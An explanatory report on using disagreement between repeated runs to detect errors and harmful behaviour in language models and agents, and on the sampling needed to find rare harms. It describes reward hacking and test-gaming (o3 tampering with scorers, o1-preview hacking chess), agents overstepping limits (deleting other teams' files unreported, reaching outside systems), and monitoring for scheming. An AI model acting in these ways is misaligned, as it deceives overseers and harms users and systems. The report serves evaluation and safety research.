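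*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

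Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others and because models may share habits such as avoiding option D. Ding corrected for those habits when comparing GPT-4.1 with two smaller Claude models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 67–71% of the time, compared with an expected 31–38%. The samples were tiny, with only 14 or 15 questions per pair that both models got wrong. Whether two models share a misconception or fall for the same tempting option makes no difference to an operator, because they agree on a wrong answer either way.

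In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjust for the fact that accurate models often agree just because they are both right. Their score divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement is 14.7 percentage points above chance out of a possible 34.7, for a score of about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

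Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had higher similarity scores, even when the models came from different developers. The scores were only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason. When models graded each other's answers, they favoured models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen when a grader makes the same mistake as the model it is grading and so marks the mistake as correct.

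How much protection a second model provides depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

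If one model accepts 10% of false claims, a second accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement exposes 90% of the second model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and disagreement exposes only about half of the second model's errors.

In experiments on 15 open models, a second model exposed about 40% of the better model's errors when probes made the judgements. Probes did better than the models' own yes-or-no answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This fits the finding that a large verifier from the same family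 worked nearly as well as one from a different family.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that errors are more correlated between samples from one model (0.68 on average) than between models in the same family (0.52) or in different families (0.47). Mixing models was better than resampling one model for choosing the right answer. But agreement within one model was better for ranking problems by how likely the chosen answer was to be right, which is what an alarm has to do.

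*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about using mixed models to detect wrong answers. It compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the ten tasks included factual questions, translation and summaries. The mixed samples were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones, mainly in cases where the original model gave consistent answers. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within one model, the other models disagreed significantly more when the answer was wrong. The method worked best when a question had a single right answer.

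A second model can also help detect mistakes without generating any text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this predicted mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 model pairs.

Adding many more models also has limits, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to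 0.3 between human forecasters.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so these correlations understate how often a whole group fails together. Voting can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Some of the 17 failures may be artefacts of automatic grading, since a wrong answer key would make every model appear to fail.

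Asking about the opposite claim can also expose some consistent errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and this can be detected without an answer key. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a false claim if either model accepts it and rejects its true opposite, because that model's answers don't contradict each other.

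## Does variability tell harmful behaviour from safe behaviour?

Disagreement between runs can signal harm only if an agent causes harm on some runs and not others. It can't flag an agent that does the same harmful thing every time, and testers have found agents that misbehave on every run of some tasks. The evidence that disagreement predicts harmful actions is so far indirect, and the most relevant correlation is largely an effect of arithmetic.

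### Four cases

On repeated runs of one task, an agent may be always safe, occasionally harmful, often harmful or always harmful. Tests have produced an example of each:

- Always safe: Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments with a faulty programming test.
- Occasionally harmful: Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs in one environment when its prompt mentioned that the test measured behaviour, according to peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.
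- Often harmful: OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs against a chess engine it could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes this experiment, which the group Palisade Research carried out.
- Always harmful: OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one research-engineering task, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 report from an independent evaluator of AI models.

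The last three are examples of reward hacking. METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign because it was easy to notice. But cheating is misconduct rather than a mistake, and testers have repeated some of these tasks often enough to estimate how often it happens.

Let h be the share of runs of a task in which the agent causes harm. The probability that exactly one of two runs causes harm is then 2h(1 − h). The table applies the same reasoning to five runs.

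| Runs that cause harm | All five safe | Some safe, some harmful | All five harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 60% | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The formula gives the same result for h and 1 − h, so an agent that causes harm in 10% of runs varies as much as one that causes harm in 90%. Vaid's cheating rates were 7% for agents working alone and 94% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat. If those rates were the same on every problem, only one of two agents would cheat 13% of the time when both worked alone and 11% of the time when both had seen the cheat. Variability would therefore fall slightly even though cheating became 13 times as common.

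These calculations assume that someone has labelled each run as safe or harmful. An operator who could do that would have little use for an alarm based on disagreement between runs, because a single harmful run is direct evidence of a problem. A practical alarm has to compare things the operator can see without judging whether a run is harmful, such as tool calls or the final state of a database. These can differ between runs with the same label, and they can match even when every run is harmful.

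Runs can break the rules whether or not their results agree. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a sales task in which an agent is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. Its inbox contains one valid sale worth about $30,000 and four sales that it shouldn't record. One has too large a discount, one is for a discontinued product, one belongs to a colleague, and one still needs approval from the customer's chief executive. If one run records the discounted sale and another records the unapproved one, their spreadsheets differ, but both runs have broken the rules. If every run records the colleague's sale, the spreadsheets agree even though every run has broken the rules.

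Harmless disagreements between runs can also far outnumber harmful ones. In Mehta's test on HotpotQA, three runs failed to agree on 35% to 46% of questions. Suppose an agent's runs disagree on 40 of 100 tasks, and only one of those 40 tasks has a run that causes harm. An operator who investigated every disagreement would find 39 false alarms and one real problem.

### Wavering over harmful requests

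*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much models' answers to harmful requests vary. The study gave 876 requests from two standard safety benchmarks to four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

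Larsen's stability index is the agreement score applied to these verdicts.

| Model | Mean stability | Requests whose verdict changed | Responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Some of the changes came from mixing temperatures. With the temperature fixed at zero, verdicts changed on 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, they changed on 13% to 24%.

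Within each model, requests that drew more compliance had lower stability, with a rank correlation between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen interprets this as verdicts varying more on borderline requests. Where refusal is the norm, any compliance lowers stability automatically, so the correlation doesn't show on its own that variability is a sign of harm. If a model refuses all 20 times, its stability is 1. If it complies twice, its stability is at most 0.9, and if it complies five times, at most 0.75. The relationship reverses only when compliance becomes the most common verdict. A model that complies 18 times out of 20 has a stability of 0.9, and one that complies every time has a stability of 1.

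Because the four models refused most of the time, more compliance means less stability for most requests. Compliance and stability would therefore be negatively correlated even if each response were an independent draw with a fixed chance of compliance. On a set of requests that the models usually obeyed, the correlation would tend to be positive.

The index still has some use on Larsen's own requests, because steady compliance was probably uncommon there. Larsen describes a large group of requests that the models steadily refused and a smaller group with variable verdicts. But models often complied with requests in the variable group. Of the 3,504 pairings of a model and a request, 454 drew at least one compliant response. For these, the median number of attempts a user would expect to need to get compliance was two, which corresponds to a model that complies about half the time.

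Comparing whole models by stability would be misleading. Gemma was the most stable of the four models and refused the least. Qwen 3 refused the most and was tied for least stable. When Gemma didn't refuse, it usually complied only partly, but it complied fully in about 7% of responses, compared with 1% for Qwen 3. Larsen warns that four models are too few to establish a general relationship.

Some of the measured instability came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds at temperature zero, yet the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. Those nine are a ninth of the 81 requests on which the verdict on Qwen 2.5's responses changed at that temperature. The judge's true share of the instability may be higher, because this check covers only identical texts. For Llama, the judge gave mixed verdicts on one of 643 such requests.

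Measured variability also depends on how partial compliance is classified. Counting it as refusal lowers the average share of requests whose verdict changed from 24.9% to 11.4%, while counting it as compliance lowers the share to 17.8%.

Instability was also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same verdict. 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The categories are approximate because Larsen assigned them by keyword. Still, an alarm based on this instability would mostly flag requests where people might disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

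A simple classifier could partly predict which requests were unstable from their wording, using features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms (AUROC 0.73). Requests with obviously alarming words tended to be more stable, probably because the models had learned to refuse them.

### Misbehaviour that recurs

Before o3's release, METR ran it on two collections of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because RE-Bench lets the agent read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to exploit and may lead the agent to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software around the model, and either difference could have contributed.

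In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the running time. In another case, o3 redefined the equality test so that comparing its output with the right answer always gave "equal". An operator who compared code between runs might see two different programs, even though o3 cheated in both.

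METR also asked o3 to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and tried several additions to the prompt. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still proposed a way to cheat in its first response in 14 of 20 attempts. METR notes that the story was contrived enough that the model could tell it was made up.

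In a later reproduction of the fine-tuning task, the agent cheated in all 10 runs. With a warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in 3 of 10. The warning improved the agent's behaviour but raised the chance that two runs would differ in whether the agent cheated from 0 to about 42%. An operator who judged safety only by disagreement between runs would have concluded that the warning made the agent worse.

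The table lists the rates for single tasks in order, along with the chance that two runs would differ in whether the agent cheated. The o1-preview figure counts attempts, and the 70% is from METR's test with the story about scientists. Both Claude models were tested in the same environment.

| Agent and task | Runs with cheating | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, told that the test measures behaviour | 7% | 13% |
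| Claude Fable 5.2, not told | 34% | 45% |
| o1-preview, chess | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, not told | 57% | 49% |
| o3, fine-tuning script | 70% | 42% |
| o3, chess | 88% | 21% |
| o3, one RE-Bench task | 100% | 0% |

Judged only by disagreement between runs, o3 would look safer at chess than Fable 5.2 does in its environment without the added line, although o3 cheated far more often and never won a game fairly in the chess experiment. The low rate for Fable 5.2 also calls for caution because it was measured with a prompt that told the model about the test, and an agent can behave more uniformly because it knows it is being watched.

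Asking the agent about its behaviour may catch some cheating that is too consistent to show up as disagreement between runs. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all 10 times. But asking isn't reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

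The best repeated-run evidence on more direct harm comes from computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for ordinary requests that lead such agents to do damage. In one example, a user wanted a login account with restricted access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack. Jones and colleagues count only harmful actions that the agent took deliberately after misjudging what the user wanted, not slips such as clicking the wrong button.

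Across eight tasks, they took 152 cases in which an agent had caused harm once and ran each case five more times. Harm recurred in 57.6% of these trials and at least once in 87.5% of the cases. If every case had the same 57.6% chance of harm on each trial, all five trials would have been safe in only 0.424⁵, or 1.4%, of cases. The actual share was 12.5%, so the chance of harm must have differed considerably between cases.

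These figures don't estimate how often computer-use agents cause harm in general, because every case had already gone wrong once. In the main experiments, an automatic evaluator labelled runs as harmful, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful runs they checked. Some of the apparent variation between trials could therefore come from the evaluator, as it did in Larsen's study.

### Averages that hide the pattern

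Most published results on misbehaviour are averages over many tasks, which can't distinguish occasional harm on every task from constant harm on a few. This is true of METR's 0.7% for HCAST and of the headline results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, and each variant of a scenario runs five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

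Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on average. An agent would get that score if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of runs on each of the 25. The first agent would always do the same thing when a scenario was repeated, while the second would cheat in some but not all runs in about a third of sets of five. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8%, which could come from cheating in one run out of five on a single scenario.

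Cheating may be concentrated in a few environments. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs in most environments and in a substantial share of runs in only two, for an average of about 10%. The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that operators should check each environment separately, because almost none of them has a cheating rate near the average.

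Even a rate for one type of task can mix different patterns of behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, and every model broke the intended rules at least sometimes in most of them. Each result in the sales setting comes from 100 runs of an identical prompt, so the rate reflects variation between runs. The coding settings used 80 different problems, each with one wrong test case, so their rates are averages across problems.

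Instructions can move an agent from one pattern to another. Telling models to record only legitimate sales brought the rate of rule-breaking in the sales setting close to zero. In another setting, an agent has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of each summary. When the prompt allowed agents to skip impossible tasks, the share of runs with an invented summary fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. The same changes helped less with the faulty coding tests.

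### Harm that identical repeats don't test

Some harm appears only when the input changes. Jones and colleagues first ran each original task five times with two agents, Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator. Their main results for these agents include only tasks on which the agent caused no harm in any of the five runs. They then reworded the requests, keeping them realistic and harmless in intent. When GPT-5 proposed the changes, they found a wording that led to harm for each of Haiku's 14 operating-system tasks and each of Operator's 16.

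This method searches for wordings that lead to harmful behaviour, with up to ten rounds of changes, so it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter them. But it shows that an agent can behave safely in five runs of the same request and harmfully after a small change to it. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency across repeated runs from robustness to changes in the input, and the same distinction applies to harm.

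In other cases, a single input is not enough to reveal the harm. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service agent must give every customer a link to rate its performance. The agent could raise its ratings by sending the link to friendly customers and withholding it from rude ones. The measure of misbehaviour is how much more often the agent omits the link for rude customers than for friendly ones.

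If the agent always sent the link to friendly customers and never to rude ones, repeated runs of either conversation would agree perfectly, even though the agent would be manipulating its ratings as much as this measure allows. To find the problem, an operator would have to compare different customers rather than repeated runs with the same one.

### No direct test so far

A direct test would measure disagreement between an agent's runs without judging whether they were harmful, and check whether disagreement was higher on tasks where the agent acted harmfully. None of the studies described here reports such a test for agents. Larsen calculates stability and compliance from the same verdicts, and the models in that study only answer questions. Vaid, METR, Jones and colleagues, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues all repeated tasks and measured how often agents misbehaved, but they did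 not test whether differences between runs predicted misbehaviour.

Other large studies can't answer the question because they don't repeat each task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The total of 1,518 runs equals the number of combinations of model, task and prompt, so each combination was apparently run only once. The strictest prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but single runs can't show whether a model that still cheated on a task would do so every time or only occasionally.

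The results on error plausibly carry over to some kinds of harm. Jones and colleagues found that vague requests to clean up files often led agents to delete too much. An agent that is unsure what such a request covers may interpret it differently from run to run, just as a model that doesn't know an answer gives different guesses. The operator could then detect the uncertainty by comparing runs before allowing any deletion.

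The argument is weaker when the task rewards misconduct. A visible scoring function or an unmet quota is the same on every run, so it can push every run toward misconduct. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems.

Evidence on failure can even be misleading about reward hacking, because a run that cheats and fools the scorer counts as a success. If an agent solves a task honestly on some runs and cheats successfully on the others, a study of failure records no failures and treats any disagreement between runs as a false alarm. An operator who tuned an alarm on those grades would train it to ignore the difference between honest work and cheating.

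## How many runs does it take to find a rare harmful action?

An operator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs in 1% of runs, and about 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000. Most of the agent experiments described so far repeated each task ten times or fewer. That is enough to study mistakes, which are common, but not to learn much about rare harm.

### What a clean record rules out

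If each run causes harm with probability h, independently of the others, then the probability that all n runs are harmless is (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 0.01 and n = 5 this is about 0.95, so a set of five runs would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

If none of n runs causes harm, the upper limit on the harm rate h at 95% confidence is the value for which (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one harmful run would exceed 95%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small h, ln(1 − h) ≈ −h, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

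| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that this many runs would reveal a 1% harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

The shortcut is poor for very small samples (it gives 60% for five runs) but accurate from about 30 runs. It is much tighter than the Hoeffding bound, which gives a limit of about 8% for 300 clean runs.

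Even a harm rate below 1% can mean many harmful events once an agent is in wide use. An agent that causes harm once in 10,000 runs would pass a 300-run test 97% of the time, then cause about 100 harmful events in a million deployed runs. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so an agent with five clean runs may never cause harm at all. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

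The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If a monitor catches only a share d of harmful runs, the limit rises to 3/(nd). If it catches half, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2% after 300 runs without an alarm.

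OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents over five months, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts. Even ten million runs without a top-level alarm would put the rate of such alarms below 3 in 10 million. The upper limit on the rate of scheming itself is higher by an unknown factor, because nobody knows d, the share of scheming that the monitor would catch. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but those were cases that people could notice.

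Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes models that gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 transcripts would have about a 1% chance of including one. A fourth incident was found later in a batch of transcripts that the first review had missed.

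All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. More runs of a correctly isolated test could not have exposed this problem.

### How to spend 500 runs

An operator with a fixed number of runs can test many scenarios once or a few scenarios repeatedly. Suppose harm occurs in 1% of runs overall, and the operator picks scenarios at random from those the agent will meet. The table compares three ways to divide 500 runs among scenarios, under four assumptions about how harm is distributed across scenarios. The last column gives the chance that harm recurs when the operator repeats a scenario that has just produced it.

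| Where the harm lies | 500 scenarios, 1 run each | 100 scenarios, 5 runs each | 10 scenarios, 50 runs each | Harm recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario, 1% of runs | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% of scenarios, 10% of runs | 99% | 98% | 65% | 10% |
| 2% of scenarios, half of runs | 99% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| 1% of scenarios, every run | 99% | 63% | 10% | 100% |

The three plans do equally well if every scenario carries the same risk. But if 1% of scenarios always produce harm, repeating a scenario adds nothing to its first run, so the plans effectively test 500, 100 and 10 cases.

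Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows why running a new scenario is never worse, on average, than repeating an old one. Two runs of different scenarios are both clean with probability (1 − E[h])², where E[h] is the average rate of harm. If both runs use the same scenario, the probability of missing the harm rises by Var(h). However, a new scenario may take more work to build than an old one takes to repeat, which can justify some repetition.

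Repeats are most useful after a harmful run, because they show which row of the table applies. An operator could use 450 runs for new scenarios and keep 50 for repeating any that produce harm. The chance of finding the harm would fall only from 99.3% to 98.9%, and each of the four or five expected harmful runs could be repeated about ten times. If the harm recurs every time, the scenario itself is the problem, but if it never recurs, the risk is probably spread across more scenarios. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* found that harm recurred in 57.6% of repeats, far from the rate in the first row, although those cases came from a deliberate search for risky wordings.

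Repeated runs also help an operator judge how precise an average score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five outcomes for each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that without repeating some tasks. The paper's method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then uses the number of disagreements to calculate a confidence interval. In tests on recorded outcomes, its intervals were narrower on average than those from the same number of runs (1,100) chosen at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

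Repeating every question is wasteful even for measuring accuracy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an optimized mix of questions, prompt wordings and repeats at the same cost.

Evaluators can also use early results to choose which scenario to run next. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested this on 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent across 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench. Each scenario has a fixed impact score, from 1 (a lookup) to 5 (an irreversible action). Before every run, the method draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, based on its features and the results so far. It multiplies that rate by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. With 50 runs, it found 86%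 of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 25% for spreading the runs evenly.

That advantage would mostly disappear for rare harm. The evenly spread runs must have failed at least a quarter of the time to reach their score, so the method had plenty of failures to learn from. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, the first 50 runs would almost certainly not include it. The measure also counts each repeated failure of one scenario as a new discovery, which rewards going back to known problems. The impact scores are still useful because they are available before any run, so an operator can start with scenarios that involve payments or deletions.

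All these calculations assume that the test scenarios resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes building such scenarios from recent conversations by removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write it instead. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of undesirable behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a form of reward hacking in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search.

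OpenAI also applied the method to 120,000 runs of internal coding agents, with another model simulating the tools so that the agents couldn't damage real systems. Even with realistic scenarios, a sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

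### Forecasting from near misses

Plain counting records only whether each run caused harm. If no run did, a scenario with a 1% chance of harm looks the same as one with no chance. Several methods estimate these small probabilities and use them to predict harm that testers have not yet seen.

Such near misses are common in single answers. Larsen found many within 20 samples per request, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used up to 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 requests harmfully at temperature zero, but it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples and less safe after 1,000, so the ranking of models can depend on the number of samples.

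Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. In a simplified example, suppose a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

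In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the tests covered only single replies by models that do not reason at length. Harmless-looking changes in wording also shifted the probabilities greatly. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

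*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using how risk varies across queries. It estimates the probability p that each query produces the behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory suggests that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

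Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% have p of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have p of at least 0.001. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 2.25 for 10,000 queries, or p = 0.6%, and 1.69 for 100,000 queries, or p = 2%. The actual method fits a line through all ten points instead of two.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler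 method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query's risk would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

The test closest to agent behaviour gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. It used 100,000 sets of instructions, which assigned the model roles such as sales or medical assistant. Forecasts based on a small test were off by an average of 5 percentage points when predicting the highest probability of choosing the bad option. The error was 14 points on the questions that mattered most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the likelier choice. A model's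 answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does with real tools.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The forecasts also require some test queries with at least a small probability of producing harm. If 1% of queries always produce harm and the rest never do, a small test may yield ten probabilities of exactly zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

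*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's replies, not its internal probabilities. The method finds the prompts that produce, for example, the most severe tenth of responses, then searches near those prompts for the most severe tenth again. Three such steps reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The method estimated tail probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviours tested were overlong and repetitive answers, which vary in severity. An action such as deleting a database may have no milder version to guide the search. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities do not describe ordinary use.

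### Searching the tree of likely trajectories

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) explores an agent's possible runs systematically instead of drawing them at random. These runs form a tree that branches wherever the model could write something different. The method extends branches a few tokens at a time, carries out tool calls in a test environment, and uses another model to judge safety. It first explores branches broadly, then focuses on those that seem most likely to become unsafe. It drops any branch that is much less likely than a typical text of the same length.

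In theory, the resulting safety score equals the total probability of the safe trajectories divided by the total probability of all trajectories above the cutoff. If two safe trajectories have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and an unsafe one has 0.1, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Lin and colleagues tested four older open models on 72 prompts from an agent safety benchmark, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average score, 0.53, just ahead of Llama-3.1-70B at 0.52. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88 on prompts where all four models had behaved safely in a single run at temperature zero, so the search found unsafe trajectories that the single run had missed. The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average, and for most models it used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples.

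Although the score is defined as a probability, the experiments reported the share of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. In the example above, that share would be two out of three, or 0.67, even though unsafe behaviour has only a one-in-eight chance. Because the search favours unsafe branches, a score of 0.88 does not mean that the agent would cause harm in 12% of real runs.

Lin and colleagues also compared the search only with one run per prompt. The search takes about as much compute as 10 to 20 samples, so a more informative comparison would be with that many random runs, which might have found many of the same problems. Even a perfect score would not cover trajectories below the likelihood cutoff, and the method counts a malformed tool call as safe, which can make a weak agent look safer than it is. The search can still give an operator an unsafe trajectory to examine,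 along with its likelihood, before the agent takes that path in real use.

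## Do more capable models fail more consistently or less?

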